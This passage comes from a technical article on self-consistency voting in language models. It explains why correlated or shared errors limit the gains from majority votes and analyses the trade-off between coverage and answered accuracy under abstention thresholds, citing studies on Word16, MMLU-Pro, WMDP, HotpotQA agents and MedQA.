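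Using different models doesn't remove the correlation between errors either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied a panel of nine models that labelled texts. Bay and Yearick put the average correlation between the panel's errors at about 0.39, which makes the nine votes roughly as informative as two independent ones. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every possible group of three from 30 models and found that a majority vote beat the best member in only 9.98% of the groups. Groups with more errors in common tended to gain less. Beating the best of three different models is harder than beating the average variant of one model, because a vote among different models counts the weaker ones equally.

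### Scattered and shared errors

The correlation only reflects whether each vote is right or wrong. With more than two options, the outcome also depends on whether the wrong votes go to the same answer. If four of ten votes are right, the right answer loses when the other six all go to one option, but wins when they are split evenly among three.

Li and Li (2026) prove a general version of this in *From Discovery to Decision*. In any list of replies, giving several different wrong answers the same label, without changing the right answers, can never turn a lost vote into a won one. The merged wrong answer has at least as many votes as any of the answers that went into it, and the right answer has the same number as before. For this to hold when votes tie, the merged answer must have at least as much priority over the right answer as its parts had. The proof works on each list of replies separately,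 so it doesn't assume independence.

The effect can be very large. In their example, each of 16 independent calls gives the right answer with probability 30%, no usable answer with probability 10%, and a wrong answer with probability 60%. The right answer loses all ties. The only thing that changes is the number of equally likely wrong answers:

| Number of different wrong answers | Accuracy of one call | Accuracy of the vote over 16 calls |
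|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 30% | 27.7% |
| 4 | 30% | 53.0% |
| 8 | 30% | 71.9% |
| 16 | 30% | 83.0% |
| 32 | 30% | 88.7% |

This helps explain why voting often does well on mathematics problems, where errors can produce many different wrong numbers. A question with four options has only three wrong answers, so errors are more likely to agree.

The chance that two wrong replies agree does not by itself determine how accurate the vote is. Li and Li show this with two invented models, both right 30% of the time. Two wrong replies agree with probability 35.0% for the first model and 34.0% for the second, yet the second model's vote is less accurate, at 29.5% against 30.9%. The main reason is that the second model's most common wrong answer has a probability of 37%, compared with 29% for the first.

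### Sorting sixteen words

Li and Li also tested whether permuting the input can scatter errors in practice. In their task, Word16, a model has to sort 16 words and keep any repeated words. They gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, 256 of these lists. In the resampling condition, the model received each list 16 times in the same order. In the other condition, they shuffled the list before each call. Both conditions used a temperature of 0.7 and took the most frequent sorted list as the answer.

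| | Same list each time | Shuffled each time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the vote | 57.4% | 78.5% |
| Average votes for the most frequent wrong answer | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Chance that two calls agree on a wrong answer | 9.1% | 3.7% |

Shuffling raised the vote's accuracy by 21.1 points (95% interval 14.1 to 28.1) compared with a vote over the same number of resampled answers. It corrected the vote on 74 lists and made it wrong on 20. The accuracy of individual calls changed by only −0.2 points (95% interval −2.7 to 2.2), so the gain didn't come from an easier prompt, and the equal number of answers means it didn't come from asking more often. Most plausibly, shuffling made the model repeat the same mistake less often, although it may have changed the replies in other ways too.

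The result held up on 384 new lists, where shuffling raised the accuracy of the vote from 59.6% to 74.2%. About a third of individual calls were right in each condition, which also shows that the correct answer can win the vote even when most calls are wrong.

The size of the gain depends on the model. For the smaller Qwen3.5-2B, shuffling raised accuracy from 65.6% to 72.3%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Shuffling had less to fix because this model's mistakes were already more scattered, and its most frequent wrong answer averaged only 1.8 votes. Without shuffling, the 4B model was 12 points more accurate than the 2B model on single calls but 8 points less accurate after voting, though the 8-point difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, the model with the highest single-prompt accuracy may not be the most accurate after voting.

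Other methods did as well or better on this task. On the new lists, resampling at a temperature of 1.0 without shuffling gave 76.6%, slightly above the result with shuffling, though it also raised the accuracy of individual calls by three points. A simple check that threw out any reply with missing or extra words raised the accuracy of the vote without shuffling from 59.6% to 89.1%. With that check in place, shuffling added only about three points. An ordinary sorting program gets every list right. Word16 is good evidence that permuting the input can scatter errors, but it isn't evidence of how common that kind of error is elsewhere.

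### Ordinary multiple-choice questions

The same researchers ran the comparison on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. They used Qwen3.5-4B again, with 16 calls at a temperature of 0.7, and either kept the order of the options or shuffled it for each call. They did this on three separate sets of questions:

| Questions | Vote, same order | Vote, shuffled options | Difference in points (95% interval) |
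|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 75.4% | 81.6% | +6.3 (3.1 to 9.8) |
| 384 | 73.7% | 76.3% | +2.6 (−0.3 to 5.5) |
| 768 | 74.7% | 75.0% | +0.3 (−1.6 to 2.1) |

The gain on the smallest set looks substantial, but that set left out about a third of the candidate questions because of their wording, partly for harmless uses of the word "a". The largest set gives the most precise estimate, and there shuffling made practically no difference. It made none that they could detect at a temperature of 1.0 either. Li and Li warn that the three sets differ in several ways, so we can't say why the gain shrank. I would put most weight on the last row. (Errors did become somewhat more scattered on that set, just not enough to change many results.)

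Voting without shuffling helped on these questions, raising accuracy on the largest set from 68.7% for single calls to 74.7%. But about 9% of calls gave no usable answer, so part of the gain comes from replacing failed replies, as it may have for Claude Haiku 4.5 on MMLU. This effect is far stronger in another of the paper's tasks, finding the shortest path through a network, where more than half of the calls failed to give a valid path. Single calls were right 43.0% of the time and the vote 92.5%, while shuffling the input made no clear difference.

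Shuffling also removed a smaller proportion of the repeated mistakes on MMLU-Pro than on Word16. Li and Li took the most frequent wrong answer from the first eight unshuffled calls and measured how often it came back. On Word16, it made up 14.7% of later unshuffled calls and 6.9% of shuffled calls. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 42.8% and 35.0%. Shuffling changes little when the model picks a wrong option because of its content.

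Results from older models are worse. In *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, Zong, Yu and colleagues (2024) took a vote over all 24 orders of the options on MMLU. InternLM-20B improved from 59.1% to 60.3%, but Llama2-7B fell from 40.9% to 33.6%, and seven of the nine models did worse with voting than with the original order alone. The original order wasn't unusually favourable to Llama2-7B, whose accuracy also averaged 40.9% when the researchers placed the right answer in each of the four slots in turn.

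Ties may explain part of the loss. A model that always picks the same slot gives each option six of the 24 votes. It would score 25% if the system broke that four-way tie at random, but 0% if ties counted as wrong. Falcon-7B, which strongly preferred slot A, fell from 31.7% to 4.4%, far below the 25% expected from guessing.

### Scoring and judging

Voting can also fail to help because the replies hardly differ. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, Frohn (2026) had four models score 900 conversations in which school students explained their answers to mathematics questions. The models judged whether each student had met two or three criteria, and the majority view of three human raters counted as correct. Each model answered the same prompt one, three, five or seven times at a temperature of 1, so this was again resampling.

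Going from one call to seven produced no significant gain in accuracy (p = 0.379). The table uses kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Model | Agreement with humans, one call | Agreement with humans, seven calls | Agreement among its own seven calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.750 | 0.761 | 0.887 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.756 | 0.767 | 0.903 |
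| GPT-5.4 | 0.701 | 0.714 | 0.942 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.713 | 0.720 | 0.966 |

Each model's replies agreed with each other much more than with the human raters. A vote can only correct a reply if the other replies differ from it, and here they rarely did. Frohn also describes an earlier study by Xue and colleagues, in which five calls to the same model improved agreement with human scores by less than 1%.

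In this experiment, the apparent benefit of voting depends heavily on the baseline. A single call to GPT-5.4 Nano had a kappa of 0.564 at temperature 0 and 0.750 at temperature 1. The seven-call vote was much better than the temperature-0 call, but nearly all of that improvement came from the temperature rather than from voting.

Repeated calls seemed much more useful in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, where Lail and Markham (2026) used language models to judge the replies of other models. Each of the 1,753 test cases had four candidate replies, one of which was the best. The judge scored each candidate from 1 to 10, either once or eight times, again with an unchanged prompt. GPT-5.4 picked the best reply in 71.7% of cases with one call per candidate and in 81.5% with eight. The gain was 14.4 points for the mini version and 19.1 for the nano version, and most of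 it came with the first three calls.

These gains are not directly comparable with those from a vote, because Lail and Markham averaged the scores, and an average can use small differences that a vote would discard. They also counted every tie for first place as an error. With one call, whole-number scores tied in 20.4% of cases, while averages over eight calls tied in only 4.5%. If every tie had been between the best reply and one other, breaking ties at random would have raised the two accuracies to about 82% and 84%, leaving a gain of only two points. That assumption is extreme, so the real gain is probably larger, but much of the reported improvement may come from breaking ties.

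## What a threshold does to accuracy and coverage

Even when voting corrects few answers, the vote share can help separate right answers from wrong ones, mainly because it sorts questions by difficulty. A model tends to repeat its answer when a question is easy for it and to split its votes when it is guessing.

Suppose that half the questions in a test are easy, so that each reply is right 90% of the time, and that on the other half the model guesses between two answers. With five independent votes per question, the results are:

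| Threshold (votes of 5) | Coverage | Easy questions among those answered | Answered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 65% | 71% | 85% |
| 5 | 33% | 90% | 95% |

At every threshold, the system is right on half of the guessed questions it answers and on more than 99% of the easy ones. Accuracy on the answered questions rises with stricter thresholds almost entirely because the system abstains on more of the guessed questions.

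Plotting answered accuracy against coverage gives a curve with one point for each threshold. As the threshold rises, coverage can only fall. Answered accuracy usually rises, but not always. Going from four votes to five removes the questions whose top answer has exactly four votes, which raises accuracy only if the system was right less often on those questions than on the ones that remain. The curve has few points when there are few votes, so a developer in this example who wants to answer half of the questions has to choose between answering 65% and 33% of them.

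### Unanimity over permuted prompts

The most direct measurements come from two studies that permuted the answer options and looked at the questions on which every order gave the same answer. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, tested Jev, the proprietary model that assigns probabilities directly to the options. They used two sets of four-option questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone to build weapons or attack computer systems, and ran each question under the four cyclic shifts:

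| | WMDP-Cyber | WMDP-Bio |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,987 | 1,273 |
| Accuracy with one order | 63% | 85% |
| Coverage if all four orders must agree | 62.6% | 89.4% |
| Answered accuracy if all four must agree | 78.7% | about 89% |
| Same answer to four identical requests | 90.8% | 97.6% |

The 89% follows from the ratio of the two error rates reported for WMDP-Bio. Most of the disagreement comes from the order of the options, since the answers to four identical requests rarely disagreed. On WMDP-Cyber, requiring unanimity raised accuracy on the answered questions by about 15 points but left more than a third of the questions unanswered. A plurality vote would have answered about 43% of those correctly.

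A single request did about as well here. Jev returns a probability for each option. When Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares left out the 40% of WMDP-Cyber questions on which its top probability was lowest, it got 78.9% of the rest right. That is almost the same accuracy and coverage as voting, with a quarter of the requests. Similarly, Khan and colleagues found that on two very small models, agreement between four orders ranked answers only slightly better than the confidence from one. Voting is more useful when a model gives no probabilities or poor ones.

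Agreement and correctness would be somewhat linked even if the answers changed at random, because correct answers always match each other and wrong ones may not. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares simulated a model with the same accuracy and consistency as Jev but no preference for any position. Its unstable answers on WMDP-Cyber were wrong 5.4 times as often as its stable ones, compared with 2.9 times for Jev. So the data don't show that sensitivity to order causes the errors. A threshold only requires the two to be correlated, but the correlation is weaker in Jev than in the simulated model.

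Song and colleagues required agreement between eight replies, and did so both with the options in eight different orders and with eight identical requests. This shows what permuting adds to a threshold:

| | Eight identical requests: coverage | Answered accuracy | Eight orders: coverage | Answered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (two versions) | 84–85% | 54–55% | 58–59% | 62–63% |
| AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1 | 100% | 48% | 64% | 58% |

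AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1, an open imitation of Jev, repeated its choice on all 1,700 questions when the order stayed fixed, so no threshold on resampled answers could make it abstain. With eight orders, it abstained on 36% of the questions and avoided about two wrong answers for every right answer it lost. The ratio was similar for Jev. For a model like GPT-6.1-sol, whose answers varied about as much under repetition as under reordering, a threshold on repeated answers would exclude about as many questions as a threshold on reordered ones.

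Even unanimous answers vary widely in accuracy across models and tests. Jev's were right 62–63% of the time on the main set of questions but 91–92% of the time on 300 questions from MMLU-Pro. Among the twelve imitations of Jev, the figure on the main set ranged from 30% to 66%. Requiring unanimity can also reject many correct answers. GLM-5.3-Flash was unanimous on only 35% of the questions, and the published figures imply that a plurality vote would have been right on about half of the rest.

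Both studies report only the two ends of the curve, plurality voting and unanimity. *Set-LLM* (2025) comes closer to the middle by plotting the number of votes for the winning answer against accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks. More votes went with higher accuracy on average, though less clearly on CommonsenseQA. We have to turn to resampling for measured thresholds between the two ends.

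### The k-of-n model

Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues worked out what should happen at every threshold when a system asks the identical question n times and requires k votes. Their model sorts the possible replies to a question into the right answer, the most popular wrong answer (which they call specious), and all the other wrong answers. Two numbers describe the question:

- bewilderment, η = the probability that a reply is one of the other wrong answers
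- deceptiveness, δ = the probability that a reply is the specious answer, given that it is either that or the right one

One reply is therefore right with probability (1 − η)(1 − δ) and specious with probability (1 − η)δ. Asking how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry" is their example of a question that deceives models. Asking how many jelly beans are in a jar is their example of a bewildering one, since the guesses spread over many numbers. (The paper's definitions in words apply the two steps in the opposite order and don't match its formulas. The theorems rest on the formulas.)

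If c replies give the right answer and i give the specious one, that combination has the probability

P(c, i) = n! / (c! i! (n − c − i)!) × [(1 − η)(1 − δ)]^c × [(1 − η)δ]^i × η^(n − c − i)

Adding up the combinations gives the three outcomes:

- P(correct) = the sum of P(c, i) over all cases with c ≥ k and c > i
- P(incorrect) = the sum of P(c, i) over all cases with i ≥ k and i > c
- P(no consensus) = 1 − P(correct) − P(incorrect)

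P(correct) is the overall accuracy, and P(correct) + P(incorrect) is the coverage. Take a question with η = 0.2 and δ = 0.25. Each reply is right with probability 60%, specious with probability 20% and wrong in some other way with probability 20%. Five votes then give:

| Threshold k | Correct | Incorrect | Coverage | Answered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.3% | 9.2% | 89.4% | 89.8% |
| 2 | 79.8% | 9.0% | 88.8% | 89.9% |
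| 3 | 68.3% | 5.8% | 74.0% | 92.2% |
| 4 | 33.7% | 0.7% | 34.4% | 98.0% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.03% | 7.8% | 99.6% |

If the specious answer had the 60% and the right answer 20%, the "correct" and "incorrect" columns would swap. Answered accuracy would then fall from 10.2% to 0.4% as the threshold rose. A stricter threshold therefore raises answered accuracy on questions where the model's most likely answer is right and lowers it where that answer is wrong. The effect on a whole test depends on the mix of these two kinds of question. The paper's three theorems concern the other two measures, not answered accuracy.

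By Theorem 1, overall accuracy never rises as the threshold increases. Any set of replies that produces a right answer with a threshold of k + 1 votes also produces it with a threshold of k. This is true of each set of replies separately, so the votes don't have to be independent, and the theorem also holds for permuted prompts.

Theorem 2 shows that coverage never rises with the threshold either, for the same reason. The paper prints the inequality backwards, as Y(k) ≤ Y(k + 1), where Y is the coverage, but the theorem's title and proof both require Y(k + 1) ≤ Y(k).

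Theorem 3 uses a threshold of one vote, which is the best for overall accuracy. As the size of the vote, n, grows, the probability of a correct result approaches 1 if δ is below one half, 0 if δ is above it, and one half if δ is exactly one half. Bewilderment only affects how fast the probability approaches its limit.

Bewilderment matters much more if the threshold is a fixed share of the votes. With very many votes, the leading answer's share settles at its probability, which is (1 − η) times the larger of δ and 1 − δ. In the example this is 60%, so the system would always answer at a threshold of 0.5 and always abstain at 0.8. Extra votes make the decision to answer depend less on chance, but they don't push coverage towards 100%.

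### How well the assumptions hold

The k-of-n model assumes that the other wrong answers never win because each is less popular than the specious one, but a less popular answer can win a small vote by chance. If all the "other" replies in the example gave a single answer, almost as popular as the specious one, the chance of an incorrect result would roughly double, and answered accuracy at three votes would be about 85% instead of 92%. At four votes, the difference is only two points. The assumption matters little when errors scatter over many numbers, as in arithmetic, and more when a question has only three wrong options.

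The formula also assumes that the votes on a question are independent and share the same probabilities. This assumption is realistic for resampling, since Bay and Yearick found almost no correlation between repeated answers to the same problem. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues tested it on one kind of arithmetic problem by estimating δ and η from the replies and simulating votes with those values. The simulated votes correlated strongly with the real ones.

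The formula fits permuted prompts less well because each order has its own probabilities. A model that always replies A votes for a different option under each of the four cyclic shifts, so no two votes agree. Under the formula's assumptions, three or more votes would match about 20% of the time.

### Arithmetic and heart reports

Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues ran two sets of experiments, both with resampled answers. In the arithmetic experiments, they gave 50 copies of Llama3-70B-Instruct multiplications and expressions with several operations, and told them to reply with a single number and no working. In the medical experiments, they used Llama3-8B-Instruct to read 500 reports by heart surgeons and anaesthetists at two Philadelphia hospitals and extract the ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat) and how badly the mitral valve was narrowed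 or leaking.

The paper plots coverage without giving numbers in the text, but we can calculate an upper limit from the other results. Raising the threshold never adds correct answers, so coverage at a strict threshold is at most the best overall accuracy divided by the accuracy on the questions answered at that threshold.

| Task | Accuracy without a strict threshold | Answered accuracy with one | Highest possible coverage |
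|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.61 | 0.88 | 69% |
| Several operations | 0.48 | 0.65 | 74% |
| Ejection fraction | 0.94 | 0.98 | 96% |
| Narrowed mitral valve | 0.85 | 0.94 | 95% |
| Leaking mitral valve | 0.70 | 0.93 | 80% |

The most useful result is in the last row, where a single reply was wrong on 30% of the reports and a strict vote gave a wrong answer on at most about 6%. A person would still need to read at least a fifth of the reports. Coverage is therefore at most four fifths and may be well below that, though Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues call the loss relatively modest.

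Voting without a strict threshold did much less. It raised accuracy by four points on each of the two valve questions and made no difference to accuracy on ejection fraction or arithmetic. When the model could show its working, it solved much harder arithmetic problems. Voting did improve accuracy in that setting, and strict thresholds still improved the accuracy of the answers it gave.

### Agents that search for answers

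The gap between voting and abstaining is also wide for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in several steps. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested agents that could search for an article, read it and then answer. The test used 200 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different articles. Each of four models answered each question ten times, resampling from the same prompt at a temperature of 0.7. Mehta then drew smaller groups from the ten runs. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

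| Model | One run | Vote over three runs | Accuracy when all three agree | Coverage when all three agree | Vote accuracy on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% | 70% |

Voting raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.0 points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised it by 6 to 14 points for every model except Gemini 3 Pro. However, most of the answers withheld under this rule were right, even for the models it helped, so the rule is reasonable only if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

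Mehta also tried groups of five runs, which give a fuller curve:

| Model | Three of five: accuracy / coverage | Four of five | Five of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.6% / 80.3% | 86.7% / 63.8% | 88.7% / 44.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.2% / 82.5% | 87.8% / 67.3% | 88.4% / 55.4% |
| GPT-5 | 84.1% / 75.3% | 86.9% / 62.3% | 90.2% / 48.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% / 83.2% | 72.4% / 71.6% | 74.3% / 58.4% |

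For Claude Sonnet 4.5, raising the threshold from four votes to five lowered coverage by 12 points and raised accuracy by 0.6 points. About 85% of the answers removed by this step had been correct. Even the loosest rule in the table left 17–25% of the questions unanswered. Some of the disagreements behind these abstentions may be differences in wording, because the agents answered in free text.

To explain why filtering worked better than voting, Mehta sorted the questions by how many different sequences of actions a model took over its ten runs and by whether its most frequent answer was right. Questions with exactly three sequences are left out:

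| Model | Consistent and right | Inconsistent and right | Consistent and wrong | Inconsistent and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.0% | 38.0% | 5.5% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.5% | 10.5% | 10.0% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 7.5% | 9.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.0% | 14.0% | 9.0% | 19.0% |

"Consistent" here means at most two sequences, and "inconsistent" means at least four. Mehta argues that an early mistake, such as searching for the wrong person, commits an agent to a wrong path, so its errors repeat and voting can't correct them. Filtering can still remove the questions on which the runs diverge, but not those the agent consistently gets wrong.

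Mehta attributes the Gemini exception to a high ratio of consistent errors to questions that were inconsistent but right. The table doesn't support this, since that ratio is higher for both Claude and GPT-5. A better explanation is that the table measures consistency by actions, while the threshold uses only final answers. Gemini gave the same wrong answer in all three runs on about 17% of the questions, compared with about 7% for each of the other models. Only 9% of its questions were consistently wrong when judged by actions, so it must often have reached the same wrong answer through different actions. Its actions were a good warning sign, but a threshold on final answers made no use of them. Gemini was right 86.5% of the time on questions with at most two action sequences and 41.2% of the time on questions with four or more, the widest gap of the four models.

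### Ten repetitions of the same question

Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, can move a system along the curve even when the threshold stays fixed. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models the identical multiple-choice question ten times and counted an answer as consistent if at least nine replies agreed. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, two of the models gave these results:

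| Model | Temperature | Accuracy of one reply | Coverage | Answered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.3 | 64.5% | 79% | 73% |
| | 0.7 | 63.4% | 62% | 80% |
| | 1.0 | 61.6% | 50% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.3 | 82.6% | 96% | 84% |
| | 0.7 | 82.5% | 91% | 87% |
| | 1.0 | 82.3% | 87% | 88% |

Raising the temperature barely changed the accuracy of a single reply, but it increased the disagreement between replies that the threshold relies on. This fits the suggestion by Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues that temperature raises bewilderment but does not affect deceptiveness. The strictness of a nine-vote threshold therefore depends on the temperature, and a developer who changes the temperature has to test the threshold again.

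A threshold made little difference for the larger models. Llama-3.3-70B was consistent on 94–98% of the questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered was at most 83%, compared with 80.5% for a single reply. Small models were consistent much less often, typically on 50–85% of questions, according to the published version of the study, *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2026).

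Pinhanez and colleagues required at least nine matching votes out of ten because a source that gives the same answer 99% of the time would almost always pass. But a source that does so 80% of the time would still pass about 38% of the time. Passing the test once is therefore weak evidence of 99% consistency, though the rule may still be a useful threshold.

On MedQA, a set of 1,273 five-option questions from the American medical licensing examination, the same rule raised accuracy for good models and lowered it for weak ones. At a temperature of 0.7, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 70% to 79% when it answered only 60% of the questions. BioMistral-7B's accuracy fell from 33% to 20% when it answered only 34%. Under the k-of-n model, such a fall could occur if a weak model's answers agree mostly on questions where its most likely answer is wrong.

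Position bias could also produce this agreement, because the options stayed in the same order for all ten requests. Permuting the options would spread out the votes caused by position bias. In the worst case, the old Llama-1-7B gave consistent answers to 16–20% of the questions and got none of them right. Position bias can't explain this result, because always picking the same letter should give roughly one right answer in five. Most likely, identical unreadable replies counted as agreement. Developers should exclude such replies from the vote, or the system may treat a repeated formatting failure as a confident answer.

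In another small study, agreement among resampled answers was only a moderate guide to correctness on multiple-choice questions. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) took five answers per question from four OpenAI and Anthropic models and measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree and grows as the votes spread out. On 50 MMLU questions, a randomly chosen wrong answer showed more disagreement than a randomly chosen right one 66% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 68% for school mathematics problems and 96% when the models had to follow a formatting rule. In the formatting task, however, a program had already sorted the replies by whether they obeyed the rule. Five replies that all obeyed it were therefore correct by definition, so the 96% figure is a poor guide to other tasks.

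### Noise inside the model

Disagreement can also come from disturbing the model's internal calculations. Jerge and Evans (2026), in *NoisyCoconut*, kept the prompt the same and added random noise to the numbers that a model passes from one step of its calculation to the next. They chose an amount of noise that lowered accuracy by only 2–5 points, produced five answers per question and counted the votes. Unlike permuting the prompt or resampling the words in the usual way, this method requires access to the model's internal state, which most commercial services don't give.

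The tests covered five open models and 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, including the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Without noise, no model got more than 75% of the GSM8K problems right. When all five noisy answers had to agree, every model got more than 90% of the problems it answered right, with coverage between 31.1% and 53.2%. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, rose from 62.0% to 95.2%, but it answered only 31.4% of the problems.

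Across the models and benchmarks, answers with low agreement were typically wrong 40–70% of the time, while unanimous answers were generally wrong less than 15% of the time. Even the loosest rule, which required two matching answers out of five, improved accuracy by roughly ten points over a single answer. Part of that gain may come from voting and part from abstaining, since the system abstained when all five answers differed.

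The main comparison is with one deterministic answer. It doesn't show whether the noise produces a better accuracy-coverage curve than five ordinary resampled answers or five permuted prompts, neither of which requires access to the model's internals.

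## When the gain appears only at a low threshold

A stricter threshold usually raises answered accuracy, but Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues prove that it can never raise overall accuracy. This is because a right answer that the system withholds counts as a miss in overall accuracy, while answered accuracy leaves out abstentions. A developer who wants to get more questions right than a single prompt does therefore needs a low threshold, often so low that the system hardly ever abstains.

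### The coverage a threshold has to keep

A vote with abstention gets more questions right than a single prompt only if

coverage × answered accuracy > single-prompt accuracy

To get more questions right than a single prompt does, the voting system needs coverage greater than single-prompt accuracy divided by answered accuracy. Answered accuracy can't exceed 100%, so coverage must always be greater than single-prompt accuracy. If a model gets 80% of questions right with one prompt, a system that abstains on 20% of them can at best match it.

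In the invented example with 100 questions, where a single prompt gets 68 right, thresholds of two, three, four and five votes change that number by +6, 0, −9 and −22. These figures have two parts:

change = right answers gained by voting − right answers withheld by the threshold

Voting gains six right answers at every threshold, but abstention withholds 0, 6, 15 or 28 of the right answers, depending on the threshold. The system can therefore beat a single prompt by at most six right answers. If voting gains only one or two right answers per hundred questions, as it often does, any threshold that withholds more than that leaves the system with fewer right answers than a single prompt.

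The table applies the condition to published results. The Jev figures come from the biosecurity study by Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, the agent figures from Mehta, and the last row from the noise experiment by Jerge and Evans. The coverage needed and the overall accuracy are calculated from the other columns.

| System and rule | What varied | One answer alone | Answered accuracy | Coverage needed | Actual coverage | Overall accuracy |
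|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev on WMDP-Cyber, 4 of 4 | Option order | 63% | 78.7% | 80% | 62.6% | 49% |
| Jev on WMDP-Bio, 4 of 4 | Option order | 85% | about 89% | 96% | 89.4% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B agent, 2 of 3 | Resampling only | 73.6% | 82.2% | 90% | 82.5% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent, 2 of 3 | Resampling only | 81.5% | 84.4% | 97% | 84.4% | 71% |
| GPT-5 agent, 2 of 3 | Resampling only | 79.6% | 83.2% | 96% | 78.8% | 66% |
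| Gemini 3 Pro agent, 2 of 3 | Resampling only | 72.2% | 71.6% | over 100% | 85.4% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GSM8K, 5 of 5 | Noise inside the model | 62.0% | 95.2% | 65% | 31.4% | 30% |

Every rule in the table gets fewer questions right than a single run. For GPT-5, coverage is below single-run accuracy, so there would have been no gain even if every answer given had been correct. The small DeepSeek model has by far the largest rise in accuracy on the questions it answers, 33 points, but it loses more than half of its correct answers.

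The agent rows are probably too pessimistic, though. With three runs, the two-vote rule abstains only when all three answers differ. Mehta's plain vote answers those questions too, and the difference between the two totals implies that it was right on 44% of them for Llama and on 69–76% for the other models. If the answers really differed, at most one of the three could be right, and picking one without further information would succeed at most a third of the time. Many of the disagreements must therefore have been the same right answer in different words, which Mehta's loose scoring accepted because it counts an answer as right if it contains the reference answer or is contained in it. Merging such answers before the vote would raise coverage, perhaps by a lot, so it is worth trying before attributing the low coverage to the threshold.

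Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues' theorem means that if voting brings no gain at the most permissive threshold, it cannot bring one at any stricter threshold. This applies to the ejection fractions and the arithmetic without working that they tested.

### An answer that leads without a majority

A low threshold matters most when the right answer is the most frequent one but rarely gets more than half the votes. Suppose each variant gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and each of three wrong answers with probability 0.2. Five variants vote independently, and the system breaks ties at random.

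| Votes for the right answer | Probability | Chance that it wins | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 or 5 | 31.7% | 1 | 31.7% |
| 2 | 34.6% | 5/9 | 19.2% |
| 0 or 1 | 33.7% | 0 | 0% |

The first row needs no further working, because no other answer can match three votes out of five. With two votes for the right answer, the other three votes can fall on the three wrong answers in 27 equally likely ways:

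- In 6 of them, each wrong answer gets one vote, and the right answer wins 2–1–1–1.
- In 18, one wrong answer gets two votes, and the right answer wins the 2–2–1 tie half of the time.
- In 3, one wrong answer gets all three votes and wins.

The chance of winning is therefore (6 + 9)/27 = 5/9. If the right answer gets only one vote, the other four fall on three wrong answers, so at least one wrong answer gets two or more and the right one loses. The contributions add up to 50.9%, almost 11 points better than a single prompt.

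Now suppose that the system requires three votes. The right answer still reaches the threshold 31.7% of the time. A particular wrong answer reaches it with probability

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 5.8%

and two answers can't both have three votes out of five, so the three wrong answers together reach it 17.4% of the time. Coverage is 31.7% + 17.4% = 49.1%, and answered accuracy is 31.7/49.1 = 64.6%. The given answers are much more reliable than a single reply, but overall accuracy is only 31.7%, well below the single prompt's 40%. The threshold has thrown away all the wins with two votes, and these were the whole reason why voting helped.

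| Rule | Coverage | Answered accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 100% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Most frequent answer, ties broken at random | 100% | 50.9% | 50.9% |
| Most frequent answer, abstain on ties | 68.3% | 57.7% | 39.4% |
| At least three votes | 49.1% | 64.6% | 31.7% |
| At least four votes | 10.7% | 81.2% | 8.7% |

Any gain here depends on how the system handles ties. If it abstains on them, it scores slightly below the single prompt, even without an explicit threshold. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues suggest querying more copies of the model until the tie breaks, and describe a random choice as only slightly worse. In this example, querying until one of the tied answers gets another vote would pick the right answer in two out of three ties that include it, raising overall accuracy to 54.8%.

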